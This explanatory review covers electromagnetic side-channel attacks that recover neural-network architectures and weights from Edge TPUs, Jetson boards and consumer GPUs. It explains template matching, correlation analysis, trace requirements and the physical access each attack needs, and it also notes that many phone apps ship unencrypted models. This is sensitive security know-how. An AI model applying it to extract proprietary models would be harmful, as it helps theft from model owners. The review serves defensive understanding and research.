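Measuring a chip from outside its package does no damage, whereas opening the package may destroy the chip. When a chip computes, its changing currents produce a changing magnetic field, which a small coil near the package can pick up. Edge devices are the easiest targets because an attacker can buy one.

An attacker needs a model's architecture before its weights. In slides for a talk on their *BarraCUDA* attack, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) compare the architecture to an encryption algorithm and the weights to its key. One electromagnetic trace may reveal much of the architecture, but recovering a weight may take millions of traces because it alters the signal so slightly.

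Research on both steps goes back to *CSI Neural Network* (2018), better known as CSI-NN, the title of its 2019 version. It recovered the layers, activation functions and weights of small networks on a simple microcontroller. According to *BlackJack* (2023), CSI-NN's copies lost less than 1 per cent in accuracy. Such a microcontroller does its calculations more or less one at a time, whereas an accelerator does many at once, so their signals overlap. Two later attacks, TPUXtract and BarraCUDA, which both first appeared before 2025, showed that accelerators leak too. The current debate about how far such attacks can go starts from these two.

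### Recovering the architecture from a Google Edge TPU

*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the Edge TPU, a small Google accelerator for devices such as cameras. Google does not publish the chip's internal design, its instruction set or how its compiler works, but the researchers could run their own models on the chip, which was enough for the attack to work.

The researchers wanted to recover every setting that defines a layer. A convolution layer, for example, slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Its settings are the number of filters, their size, the step by which they move, how the layer treats the image's edges, and the activation function (a simple operation applied to each result). The researchers considered nine options for the number of filters, six for their size and two for each of the other three settings, which gives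 432 combinations.

| Layer type | What it does | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Slides filters across all channels of an image | 432 |
| Depthwise convolution | Slides a separate filter across each channel | 48 |
| Pooling | Shrinks the image by merging neighbouring values | 48 |
| Fully connected | Connects every input to every unit | 5,000 |
| Total | | 5,528 |

Earlier attackers usually recorded traces from many models in advance and trained a classifier to recognise them. This works badly for recovering a full set of settings, because a layer's trace also depends on the layers before it. Kurian and colleagues compared two small models with identical pooling layers. The preceding convolution had 8 filters in the first model and 32 in the second, so the pooling layer in the second model processed four times as much data, and its trace looked very different.

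A classifier would therefore have to learn combinations of layers. Two layers have 5,528², or about 31 million, possible combinations, and each further layer multiplies that number by 5,528. Earlier attackers avoided this by considering only a few hundred possibilities or a set of well-known models, so their classifiers failed on models outside the training data.

TPUXtract avoids the problem by building its reference traces, called templates, during the attack:

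1. The attacker records a trace of the victim model and cuts off the start, where the chip converts the input to 8-bit numbers.
2. The attacker builds 5,528 one-layer models, one for each combination of settings, runs each on the chip and records one trace of it.
3. A program slides each template along the victim's trace and calculates how well they match at every position. The best match gives the first layer's settings and shows where that layer begins and ends.
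4. The attacker builds 5,528 two-layer models. All of them start with the layer just identified, and each has a different second layer. The second layer now receives data of the same size as in the victim, so the right template should match.
5. The attacker repeats this for each further layer until too little of the trace remains to contain another one.

The work now grows in proportion to the number of layers. A 28-layer model requires 28 × 5,528 templates, or about 155,000, instead of 5,528²⁸. Each layer took about three hours, nearly all of it for making templates. At that rate, a 28-layer model would take three and a half days, and the largest model tested, with 242 layers, would take about a month. Kurian and colleagues suggest trying the most likely settings first, because some sequences, such as two pooling layers in a row, are uncommon.

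This method identifies a model one layer at a time, so it can handle a model that nobody has seen before. A new architecture is usually a new sequence of familiar layers. But the attacker can't identify a layer whose settings are missing from the list, and the paper's list has obvious gaps. It includes only powers of two for the number of filters, and its smallest filter is 2 by 2. The MobileNet models in the tests rely heavily on 1-by-1 filters, so the researchers presumably used a longer list for them. According to the paper, an attacker can extend the list as needed, though each addition means more templates for every layer.

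### What 99.91 per cent accuracy means

The researchers tested the attack on 18 public Edge TPU models that classify images, find objects or track people's poses. For each model, they counted the changes needed to turn their predicted list of settings into the correct one, then divided that number by the length of the list to get an error rate. The accuracy is 100 per cent minus the error rate.

MobileNet V2 has 308 settings. The attack got one wrong, reading a layer of 965 units as one of 963, so the error was

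1 / 308 ≈ 0.32 per cent.

Fourteen of the 18 models had no errors, and the worst result was 99.4 per cent. The paper reports an average of 99.91 per cent.

This is an impressive result, but TPUXtract doesn't try to recover the weights. Even a thief who recovered the architecture perfectly would still have to train the model or find weights for it. The architecture can be useful if the manufacturer started from a public model, because the thief may be able to identify that model from it. Horváth and colleagues note in their survey that public, pre-trained weights could then serve as a substitute for the original ones. They would lack whatever the manufacturer had added through its own training.

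The score also leaves out part of the architecture. In many modern models, data can skip several layers and rejoin the main path later, where the chip adds the two sets of numbers or places them side by side. Kurian and colleagues could see these junctions in the trace, but they couldn't tell which earlier layer the second set came from.

The researchers found a partial solution for junctions that add numbers. They set the weights of earlier layers to zero, one after another, and the signal at the junction weakened when they reached the layer that fed into it. They could do this because they had full control of the model. A thief would have to interfere with somebody else's model, perhaps with specially designed inputs or by causing faults in the chip, which the researchers did not attempt. The method failed for junctions that place numbers side by side, because the chip does the same work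 whatever the numbers are.

For the accuracy tests, they therefore assumed that the attacker would guess these connections correctly. Of the 18 models, 17 contain such junctions. An attacker could often make a good guess from common designs, and a wrong guess didn't prevent later layers from being identified. But for a private model with unusual connections, the 99.91 per cent figure probably overstates how much of the architecture an attacker would recover.

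Kurian and colleagues informed Google, which had helped fund the research. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) has since proposed a way to add side-channel protection to Edge TPUs.

### Correlation analysis with whole numbers

Templates work for layers because an attacker can list every plausible layer. For weights, the attacker uses correlation analysis, which needs a rule that connects the numbers in a chip to the strength of its signal. A common rule is that the signal rises with the number of ones in a value's binary form. Under this rule, 15 (1111 in binary) gives a stronger signal than 9 (1001).

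Suppose a chip multiplies each input by a secret weight of 3. The attacker knows the inputs but can't see the products, so they guess several values for the weight, calculate the products each guess would give, and count the 1s in each product's binary form.

| Input | Product if the weight is 3 | Ones | Product if it is 5 | Ones | Product if it is 6 | Ones | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
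| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 15 | 4 | 18 | 2 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 15 | 4 | 25 | 3 | 30 | 4 | 13.9 |
| 7 | 21 | 3 | 35 | 3 | 42 | 3 | 13.0 |

The measurements in the last column are invented. They start from a constant background of 10, add 1 for each one-bit in the true product and include a little noise. The attacker doesn't need to know the background or the strength of the effect. They need only check whether the measurements rise and fall with the predictions, which the correlation coefficient expresses as a number between −1 and 1:

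r = Σ(h − h̄)(t − t̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(t − t̄)²)

Here h is the predicted number of ones, t is the measurement, and h̄ and t̄ are their averages. A guess of 3 gives r = 0.98 and a guess of 5 gives r = 0.32. The third and fourth measurements account for most of the gap between these correlations. If the weight were 5, the signal should be strongest for input 3, but it is strongest for input 5.

A guess of 6 also gives 0.98, because it predicts the same numbers of ones as 3. Doubling a positive whole number adds a zero to the end of its binary form, which leaves the number of ones unchanged. The attacker would need a negative input to tell the two guesses apart, however many positive inputs they measured. In the usual 8-bit format, −3 is 11111101, with seven ones, and −6 is 11111010, with six.

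The survey by Horváth and colleagues identifies such ambiguous guesses as a general difficulty in recovering weights. It reports that attackers can get better results by predicting how many bits change when a new value replaces an old one in the chip.

Many models store weights as floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, a fraction and an exponent that gives a power of two. Doubling such a number normally changes only its exponent. The predictions for 3 and 6 therefore no longer have to be identical, but the two numbers still share most of their bits. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), which argues that extracting weights is harder than it looks, analyses wrong guesses that differ from the true weight only in the exponent.

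### Recovering weights from Nvidia Jetson boards

*BarraCUDA* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) used correlation analysis on the Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots, drones and cameras. It assumes that the attacker has the device, knows the model's architecture, can see the inputs and can measure the electromagnetic field near the chip. The inputs may be random, so the attacker doesn't have to design them.

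The attack exploits the way a chip calculates a convolution. The chip multiplies each weight in a filter by an input and adds the products to a running total one by one:

s₁ = w₁x₁

s₂ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

s₃ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

The chip stores each of these partial sums, so each one affects the signal. The attacker guesses w₁ from the leakage of s₁. Once they know w₁, the only unknown in s₂ is w₂, and they continue in this way to the end of the filter.

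Guessing the weights one at a time makes the search manageable. The search covered only 16-bit values between −5 and 5, which leaves 35,330 possibilities for each weight, or about 177,000 guesses for a filter of five weights. If the attacker could measure only the final total, they would have to test all five weights together, with 35,330⁵ (about 5.5 × 10²²) possible combinations.

The first target had two convolution layers with one filter each. Each filter had five weights and a bias, so there were only 12 numbers to recover. The researchers had set these at random rather than by training. They collected 15 million traces over 10 days, or about 17 a second, and recovered all 12 numbers.

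They needed so many traces because the measurements were noisy. The Jetson Nano's GPU runs groups of 32 threads at the same time, and the attacker can't be sure which part of the chip will process a particular group. The clock was also unsteady, which made the traces hard to line up. The researchers had to discard about 60 per cent of the traces for the second layer.

In the 2024 slides, the correlation for the right weight is only about 0.01 to 0.02. With N traces, a guess unrelated to the signal typically has a correlation of around 1/√N by chance. That is 0.01 for 10,000 traces, which could hide the right weight, and 0.001 for a million.

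A million traces were often still not enough, because the correct value also has to match the traces better than values close to it. For one first-layer weight of −1.22, the best match after 3.2 million traces was −1.212, and the correct value ranked 106th. The correct value ranked first only after more than 5 million traces, and the biases took more than 10 million.

An estimate of −1.212 is less than 1 per cent off, but it may not be accurate enough. The attacker calculates the inputs to the second layer from the weights recovered in the first, so small errors carry over into every later prediction. These errors also affect the finished copy. In simulations for their survey, Horváth and colleagues added errors to the weights of three versions of the same image classifier, and the versions with more layers were more sensitive.

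### From 12 numbers to 9,564

The researchers then attacked the first layers of EfficientNet-B0, a widely used image classifier, and added a newer board, the Jetson Orin Nano. They presented the final paper, *BarraCUDA*, at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. The table uses results from the last preprint by Horváth and colleagues, and the recording times are estimates based on the speed of the 2023 experiment.

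| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit whole numbers |
| Layers recovered | First two convolution layers | First convolution layer |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Biases recovered | Yes | No |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Estimated recording time | 13 days | 2 days |

The attack on the Jetson Nano recovered almost 800 times as many parameters as the first experiment, with only a third more traces. The attacker can use the same traces to recover many weights because every run of the model uses all the weights. The researchers expect that attacking further layers would not require more traces, at least for 16-bit weights.

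The computing required grows with the number of weights. According to the 2024 slides, one weight took five minutes on a consumer GPU, so 9,564 weights would take about 33 days on one GPU, or a day on 33 of them. The researchers estimated that extracting a network with 5 million weights would cost $50,000 to $60,000, assuming a very low price of 12 to 14 cents per GPU-hour. They did not attempt this, and the 9,564 parameters they recovered are about 0.2 per cent of a network of that size.

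On the Orin Nano, 8-bit weights in the first layer were easier to guess, since each has only 256 possible values. Recovering each one took about 300,000 traces on average. But the chip can multiply four weights by four inputs in a single instruction and store only the combined result. The attacker may then have to guess all four weights at once, from 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) combinations.

The researchers avoided this in the first layer by using single-channel images, so that each partial sum depended on only one weight. According to *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026), an earlier attack on another highly parallel accelerator was similarly limited, recovering only filters with one input channel and one output channel. Colour images have three channels, so the models in many real cameras would be harder to extract.

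An attacker who can choose the inputs can instead set three of the four to zero. Three of the products are then zero, so the result depends on a single weight. Horváth and colleagues used this method on a separate network with one fully connected layer of 512 units and 784 inputs, and again needed about 300,000 traces for an average weight. All the units receive the same inputs, so the attacker doesn't have to record new traces for each unit.

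Inputs to deeper layers are harder to choose, because each depends on all the layers before it. The attacker would have to solve a system of equations to find an image that produces zeros in the right places, and the researchers say it is unclear whether this works in practice. Otherwise, the attacker can use random images and keep only the traces in which the right inputs happen to be zero. Zeros are frequent enough to make this plausible, because a common activation function turns every negative number into zero. If half of the inputs were zero, independently of one another, three given inputs would all be zero in one run out of eight, so the attacker would need about 2.4 million traces to get 300,000 useful ones.

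They did not recover the Orin Nano's biases because the software stores these as 32-bit numbers, which again have about 4.3 billion possible values.

The researchers reported the original attack to Nvidia in September 2023. Nvidia rated its severity as low and advised users to prevent physical access to secure systems. That advice is sensible for a company that can lock its Jetson boards away, but it doesn't help a manufacturer that sells a robot or camera with its model inside, because the customer rightfully has the device. The manufacturer would have to protect the calculations, for example by masking the data or shuffling the order of the multiplications, both of which slow the model down.

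### The access each attack needs

Neither team extracted a complete model. To do so, a thief would have to carry out both attacks on the same device. Kurian and colleagues say their method can be adapted to other devices. Earlier attacks on the Jetson Nano identified whole image models but could recognise only known ones, so a thief trying to steal an unfamiliar model from that device would first have to get Kurian and colleagues' method to work on it.

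| | TPUXtract | BarraCUDA |
|---|---|---|
| Possession of the device | About three hours per layer | Days to weeks |
| Position of the probe | Directly over the chip, with the cooling removed | Very close to the chip |
| Inputs | Attacker supplies random inputs of the right size | Exact values known; sometimes chosen by the attacker |
| Model's answers | Not needed | Not needed |
| Architecture | Recovered by the attack | Known in advance |
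| Other requirements | Ability to run thousands of test models on the chip | A similar device for practice, with weights the attacker can change |

The times in the table assume that the thief uses one device throughout. TPUXtract needs only one trace from the victim's device for the matching, so the thief might be able to borrow that device briefly and make the templates on another of the same type. The researchers did not claim this, and small differences between the devices or in the position of the probe could weaken the match. A brief loan would not be enough for BarraCUDA, because its millions of traces all have to come from the victim's device.

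Correlation analysis requires the exact numbers that reach the model, which are hard to determine. A thief who owns a smart camera can point it at any picture, but the numbers also depend on the lighting, the lens and how the camera's software crops and adjusts the image. The thief would need to read the processed image from the device's memory or find a way to feed in data directly. A hospital employee who attached a probe to an ultrasound machine would face the same problem, and would also have to leave the probe in place for days without anyone noticing.

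Both teams worked with development boards, which are designed to run the user's own software. They could load test models, supply inputs and make the board signal when each run began, so that they knew when to record. A finished product may allow none of this. Kurian and colleagues reduced their dependence on the board's signal by using a recognisable pattern in the electromagnetic trace to time their recordings. They also did not need administrator rights. But the thief could not make templates on a device that runs only software signed by its manufacturer, and would have to find an unlocked device with the same chip.

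The probe has to be close because the magnetic field around a small loop of current weakens roughly with the cube of the distance, so at ten times the distance the signal is about a thousand times weaker. Kurian and colleagues removed the board's fan and heat sink to get nearer to the chip, then scanned its surface in small steps to find the best position. Attackers who own the device can take their time over this, but on someone else's device the missing parts would be hard to explain and the chip might overheat. *Kraken* (2026), a successor to BarraCUDA, examines attacks from further away as well as close up. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) applies similar measurements to language models on edge devices to try to recover users' prompts and the models' answers.

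## Whether extraction reaches whole models and large GPUs

The 9,564 parameters that BarraCUDA recovered came from two layers of one model on a small edge board. Two papers from 2026 study whether correlation analysis can recover more. *Kraken*, from March, makes the analysis more efficient and tests it from up to a metre away on a language model running on a desktop GPU. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, from November, examines whether an attacker could recover a complete trained network even with perfect measurements. Péter Horváth, Lejla Batina and Yuval Yarom worked on both papers and on BarraCUDA, so the November paper partly critiques their own method.

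### More signal from each trace

Kraken's close-range target was again Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano board, but this time the chip did its calculations on Tensor Cores, units built for matrix multiplication. Large models rely on such units. They do many multiplications at once, so any single weight accounts for a smaller part of the signal.

BarraCUDA predicted the signal of a single thread, one of the small streams of calculation that a GPU runs in groups of 32. In the network that the *Kraken* researchers attacked, each group multiplied the same weight by 16 different inputs at the same moment, so they added up the predictions for all 16 results:

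P = d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₆

Each d is the number of bits that change when the chip replaces an old result with a new one. BarraCUDA's prediction contains only one of these terms, and the other 15 add to the noise.

The chip also uses each weight at other moments in the same run, because a filter slides across the whole image. The researchers combined measurements from two or three of these moments and compared them with a combined prediction, a method they call a higher-order attack. For one weight, combining three moments made the correct value the top guess after about 10,000 traces.

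The new attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. It is probably better than BarraCUDA, though not by as much as the paper implies. The paper gives its average as 300,000 traces per weight in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, and compares this with "millions" for BarraCUDA. But BarraCUDA's average for 8-bit weights on this board was about 300,000, and only the hardest weights took millions. In the new experiment, however, the chip ran nearly 50 per cent faster, on units that make the attack harder.

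The researchers isolated one weight at a time by setting three of every four inputs to zero, as in some of the BarraCUDA tests. They expect an attack that doesn't isolate weights this way to need more traces.

### A language model measured from a metre away

For its long-range test, *Kraken* ran Llama 3.2 1B, a public language model with about a billion weights, on an Nvidia RTX 4090. The antenna was placed 25 centimetres from the chip with nothing in between, and then 100 centimetres away behind glass. At these distances the antenna is in the far field, where the signal travels as radio waves and weakens only in proportion to distance, much more slowly than the magnetic field close to the chip. *Kraken* estimates that the far field starts about a centimetre from this chip, so a "far-field" attack can still take place on the same desk.

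They found several kinds of leakage, which differ greatly in their value to a thief.

| What they looked for | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many tokens the model generated | One | Clearly visible |
| Whether changing one weight changes the signal | 300,000 | Yes |
| The value of a weight, with the seven before it already known | 2 million, at 100 cm | Correct value ranked 1st, 5th and 12th in three tests |

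To test whether a weight leaks, the researchers compared traces in which it stayed fixed with traces in which it varied at random. If the two sets differ by more than chance would explain, the signal depends on the weight, though the test doesn't reveal the weight's value.

The researchers tried to recover one weight in each of three matrices in the model's first layer. They gave the attack the seven preceding weights, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. A random ranking would put the correct value in the top 12 about once in 400 attempts, so the results are good evidence of leakage. But the attacker would have picked the right value in only one of the three tests.

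A real attacker would not know the seven other weights. The GPU stores a sum that depends on all eight, and guessing eight 16-bit weights together is hopeless. The researchers propose holding the other seven inputs constant, so that those weights contribute one unknown 32-bit number. The attacker would then have to test

5,106 × 2³² ≈ 22 trillion

combinations for each weight. Comparing each of them with 4,000 averaged traces would take about a day at a trillion comparisons a second.

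The attack could still be worthwhile against a public model that a developer has adapted with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, a typical add-on might contain 32,768 numbers instead of 4.2 million. A thief could download the original weights and extract only the add-on. At one day per number, a thousand processors would take about a month for this one matrix.

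But a language model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers, so an attacker can't write a prompt that changes one input and holds the other seven constant. The researchers suggest that an attacker might have to disturb the chip with a laser to do this, and concede that it may not be practical. They say the long-range attack demonstrates leakage that nobody can yet exploit.

### Reading the architecture through a wall

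An attacker who only wants the architecture can work from further away. In February 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented ModelSpy in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*. The system uses an antenna that fits in a backpack. Parts of a GPU constantly emit radio signals, whose strength varies as the model reads and writes memory. Each kind of layer uses memory differently, so the signal changes whenever one layer ends and another begins.

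The researchers trained a neural network to turn such traces into a list of layers and their settings. Like TPUXtract, it can reconstruct previously unseen architectures. On five consumer GPUs, it identified layers with 97.6 per cent accuracy and their settings with 94.0 per cent. It was less accurate on deep models. For ResNet-101, a well-known image classifier, about a fifth of the recovered list of layers would have needed correction.

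In distance tests on one of these GPUs, layer accuracy was 86.7 per cent at five metres but fell to 42.3 per cent at seven. A concrete wall made little difference. Average layer accuracy dropped to 70.5 per cent when the training and target GPUs came from different generations, so an attacker does better by training on a GPU of the same generation as the target.

ModelSpy has a much longer range than Kraken because it detects a much coarser pattern. A layer can occupy the GPU for many milliseconds, whereas one multiplication takes a few clock cycles, each shorter than a billionth of a second. Someone in the next room might therefore learn a model's architecture without getting any of its weights.

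### A complete network under perfect conditions

Extraction experiments had usually stopped after a layer or two, so it was unclear whether better equipment would be enough to extract the rest. To rule out equipment as a limit, Qaiss, Horváth and colleagues in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* simulated an attacker who sees, without noise, how many bits change each time the chip updates a running total. The attacker also knows the architecture and the inputs.

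The simulated attack targeted three trained image classifiers with 16-bit weights. It recovers the weights one at a time, and its mistakes can carry over into later guesses. For comparison, the researchers ran the same kind of attack on AES, the standard encryption algorithm, with a 16-byte key.

| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | One step attacked | 16 | Fewer than 10 |
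| Small classifier | 8 | About 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million | More than 200,000 |

An attacker can recover the exact AES key from the traces. For the classifiers, the traces are enough to build a copy about as accurate as the original, though some of its weights are wrong. The attack on ResNet-18 still failed with 200,000 traces, and the computing for that attempt cost more than $5,000.

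The number of traces required depends far more on a network's depth than on its size. ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11, but extracting it takes over ten times as many traces. Extra weights add computation but, as with BarraCUDA, don't require new recordings. Within VGG-11, Qaiss and colleagues needed 500 traces for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. They conclude that the number grows exponentially with depth. Three networks are too few to establish a general rate, but the steady rise within VGG-11 makes the trend more convincing.

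### Why deeper layers give less away

Correlation analysis needs varied inputs. If an input is always zero, its product with the weight is also zero, and the attacker learns nothing about the weight. An image classifier discards detail from one layer to the next. A thousand photographs of cats start as very different pixels, but by the last layers the network has reduced them to similar numbers, many of them zero. AES, by contrast, is designed to spread a small change in the input through the whole output.

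An attacker can make the data in deeper layers more varied by using suitable inputs. Qaiss and colleagues found that ordinary photographs worked much better in deep layers than the random inputs common in earlier research. A filter is applied at many places in an image, so the attacker can also choose the place where a weight is multiplied by the largest number of distinct values. Without this choice of place, the attack on VGG-11 failed even with 40,000 traces.

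Earlier experiments also used networks with random weights, which are poor substitutes for trained ones. When the researchers drew the weights between −5 and 5, as BarraCUDA had done, the numbers inside the network became too large for the 16-bit format by the fourth layer. With the standard starting weights for training, the numbers shrank towards zero. In both cases the attack recovered nothing from the fourth or fifth layer onwards, but it got much further into a trained network.

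### How rounding makes different weights look alike

A 16-bit floating-point number has only ten bits for its fraction, so the gap between neighboring values grows with their size. When a chip adds a small product to a large running total, it must round the result to the nearest value it can store.

| Running total | Gap to the next number | Total after adding 0.4 | Total after adding 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
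| 8 | 0.0078 | 8.398 | 8.703 |
| 512 | 0.5 | 512.5 | 512.5 |
| 2,048 | 2 | 2,048 | 2,048 |

In the last two rows, even an attacker who could read the whole total could not tell 0.4 from 0.7. Real candidates are much closer together. Near 0.1, neighbouring 16-bit weights differ by about 0.00006. If the input is about 1 and the running total about 8, two such weights produce different totals in only about one run in 128.

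Totals tend to grow as the chip works through a filter, so the later weights are harder to recover. Qaiss and colleagues found that neighbouring candidates gave the same rounded total for about half of the inputs at the second weight, and nearly all inputs towards the end of long filters. The largest filters in VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have 4,608 weights. The rounding helps explain why even 150,000 perfect traces didn't produce an exact copy of the small classifier.

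The effect of rounding depends on how many bits the hardware uses for its running totals. Qaiss and colleagues simulated 16-bit totals, but *Kraken* reports that the RTX 4090 used 32-bit totals when it ran Llama. Near 2,048, adjacent values are about 0.0002 apart in the 32-bit format, compared with 2 in the 16-bit format. Rounding would therefore probably protect such a model much less, although nobody has repeated the whole-network experiment with 32-bit totals. Rounding should also be a smaller obstacle to extracting models that use whole numbers, which Qaiss and colleagues left for future work. The 288 weights in *Kraken* were 8-bit whole numbers, so that attack's success is compatible with the failure of the one Qaiss and colleagues tested.

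### Exact and approximate copies

A stolen model mainly has to work, so unlike a stolen encryption key, it doesn't have to be correct in every bit. The small classifier sorts photographs into ten categories with 84.45 per cent accuracy. Qaiss and colleagues got a copy with about the same accuracy from 5,000 noise-free traces, at most a thirtieth of the number needed for an exact copy. An attacker who saw only the number of ones in each total, and not how many bits had changed, needed 20,000 traces.

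An approximate copy can work this well because the rounding that confuses the attacker also removes the attacker's errors. When the researchers changed a weight by the smallest possible step, over 80 per cent of the running totals matched the originals again within a few additions. The activation function also helps because it turns negative numbers into zero, even if they are slightly wrong.

Larger errors do more harm to the copy's accuracy. If all the inputs to a layer are zero or positive, a set of weights and the same set with every sign reversed leave almost identical patterns, so the attacker can recover the reversed set by mistake. This happened in the attacks with 6,000 and 7,000 traces, and the accuracy of the copies fell sharply even though the attacker had more data than before. The attacker can correct this with a few labelled pictures from each category, by finding a category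 that the copy nearly always gets wrong and reversing the signs.

If extraction fails partway through the network, a thief can still keep the recovered layers and train the others. The more layers Qaiss and colleagues recovered, the fewer labelled images they needed to get close to the original's accuracy. The approximate copies were also as useful as the original for designing adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer.

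Sorting pictures into ten categories is a forgiving test of a stolen copy. A language model writes long answers one token at a time, so small errors could accumulate. But language models still perform decently with their weights rounded to 4 bits, which suggests that they tolerate small errors. It is an open question how accurate a stolen copy would have to be.

### Adding realistic noise

Even a little noise makes extraction much harder. Qaiss and colleagues measured noise in bits, on the same scale as the signal. With a typical error of 4 bits, extracting a working copy of the small classifier took about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000, and with 8 bits it took about 400,000. With 16 bits, 800,000 traces were not enough.

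To estimate the noise in a real measurement, they simulated BarraCUDA's experiment and increased the noise until the simulated success rate roughly matched BarraCUDA's. The estimated noise was 850 bits, while a 16-bit total can change by at most 16 bits in one step. This estimate is indirect, and a better probe position could reduce the noise.

Given 12.24 million traces at that noise level from a trained EfficientNet-B0, the image classifier that BarraCUDA had targeted, the attack recovered exactly 33.9 per cent of the first layer's weights and 1.74 per cent of the second layer's. Recovering the whole first layer would therefore take well over ten million traces. In the version that imitated BarraCUDA, the attack had recovered 86 and 76 per cent respectively, but that version used random weights and supplied the correct earlier values whenever the attack moved on to the next weight.

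The signal is still detectable at this noise level. A random 16-bit pattern typically varies by about 2 bits, so the right guess would have a correlation of roughly 2/850, or 0.002. With 12.24 million traces, an unrelated guess would typically reach only about 0.0003 by chance. The attacker can therefore rule out most values, but the closest candidates predict almost the same signal as the right one.

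Averaging repeated traces reduces noise only with the square root of their number, so cutting the noise from 850 bits to 16 would take about 2,800 repetitions of each run. For 800,000 different inputs, that is more than 2 billion recordings, which would take over four years at the speed of BarraCUDA's first experiment, about 17 traces a second. According to the simulation, even that many recordings would not be enough for the eight-layer classifier. Kraken's method of combining related results should reduce the number needed, but nobody has shown that it would reduce it enough.

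Another approach avoids reading exact values from the signal. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, use traces only to tell whether a unit is on or off, meaning whether the activation function passes on its result or turns it into zero. The attacker adjusts the input until a unit is about to switch. At that point

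w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b = 0,

and enough such points reveal the weights, apart from a common scale. The attacker needs less detail from each trace this way, but has to control the inputs very finely. Someone typing prompts into a language model can only choose from a fixed list of tokens, so the method would be hard to apply there.

### What carries over to data-centre language models

None of these attacks extracted weights from a data-centre accelerator. The closest measurement is in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), a study of ways to verify international agreements on AI. Gargiulo and Kulp put a current probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Most of the useful signal repeated fewer than 20,000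 times a second. A chip running at more than a billion cycles a second completes over 50,000 cycles during each repetition, so this part of the signal probably reveals very little about individual weights.

All other claims about extraction from data-centre models are inferred from work on smaller machines. The cost of computing is a less reliable barrier than it seems. At the rate Qaiss and colleagues paid for ResNet-18, analysing a trillion weights would cost about $450 million, several times the reported cost of training GPT-4. But they searched roughly 35,000 possible values per weight, and an 8-bit weight has only 256, which would reduce the cost to about $3 million. Noise would raise it again, because an attacker would need more traces and each one adds computation.

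Depth is probably a bigger problem for the attacker. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers, each with several sets of weights. Qaiss and colleagues think their techniques are unlikely to scale to such models. But their evidence comes from classifiers that sort pictures into only ten categories. A language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens at each step, so its deeper layers may keep more of the variety that an attacker needs.

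Data-centre operators also process many users' requests together in batches. The leakage tests in *Kraken* used batches of 32 or 128 copies of the same input, which all strengthened the same signal. An attacker who supplied only one of 32 requests would get a signal perhaps 32 times weaker, and would need about 1,000 times as many traces (32²) to compensate. The other users' requests would also add noise. A cloud company that controlled the whole batch would not have this problem.

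An attacker who writes the prompt may still not know what numbers enter the model's first layer. That layer receives a set of numbers for each token, and those numbers are themselves weights. They are public for Llama, but the owner of a private model keeps them secret, so the attacker would have to obtain them some other way before starting correlation analysis.

The same limitation applies to recent work on stealing conversations. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (October 2026), Alhalawani and colleagues took close-range measurements of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer, running Llama 3.2 1B. With 97.2 per cent accuracy, they identified which of 50 sensitive words the model had written. They could also rank words that were new to the attack, by estimating the numbers that enter the model's last layer and multiplying them by that layer's weights. Those weights are published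 for Llama, but a thief trying to steal a private model would not have them.

Neighbouring GPUs would make it harder to measure a GPU from a distance. Xiao and colleagues found that a Wi-Fi access point one metre from the target lowered layer accuracy by almost 9 percentage points, while one at two metres had little effect. A rack of identical GPUs running parts of the same model would be harder to filter out, because their signals would be similar. The researchers suggest using several antennas to separate the signals but haven't tried it. A probe right beside the chip would pick up less from neighbouring GPUs, but removing the cooling to place it there could make the GPU shut down and reveal the attack.

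Adnan Siraj Rakin, who researches such attacks at Binghamton University, similarly wrote in April 2026 on the blog Computer Architecture Today that no existing side channel can reliably recover the weights of models with billions of parameters. He expects attackers to collect coarser information instead, such as how many weights are zero or how many bits each one uses, and to combine it with training. Training would still require suitable data, which the attacker may not have.

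The danger is greater for a company that adapts a public model and ships it inside a product. The customer can download most of the weights, feed the device one request at a time and hold a probe against the chip for months. Nobody has yet extracted a complete model this way either, but an attacker would face few of the obstacles found in a data centre.

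## Protecting a model on hardware the user holds

Many products store their model as an ordinary file, so a customer can often steal it without probing the hardware. Phone apps are the least protected, because anyone can download one, unpack it with standard tools and look for the model inside.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) analysed 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores. It found 1,468 that ran models on the phone, and 602 of these (41 per cent) did not encrypt them. The researchers then ran apps with encrypted models on their own phone and copied the models from memory after the apps had decrypted them. This worked for 66 per cent of the protected apps. Some developers had encrypted their models several times, but this made no difference because the app has to remove every layer before it can run the model. The researchers deliberately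 used simple tools, so a more skilled thief might have done better.

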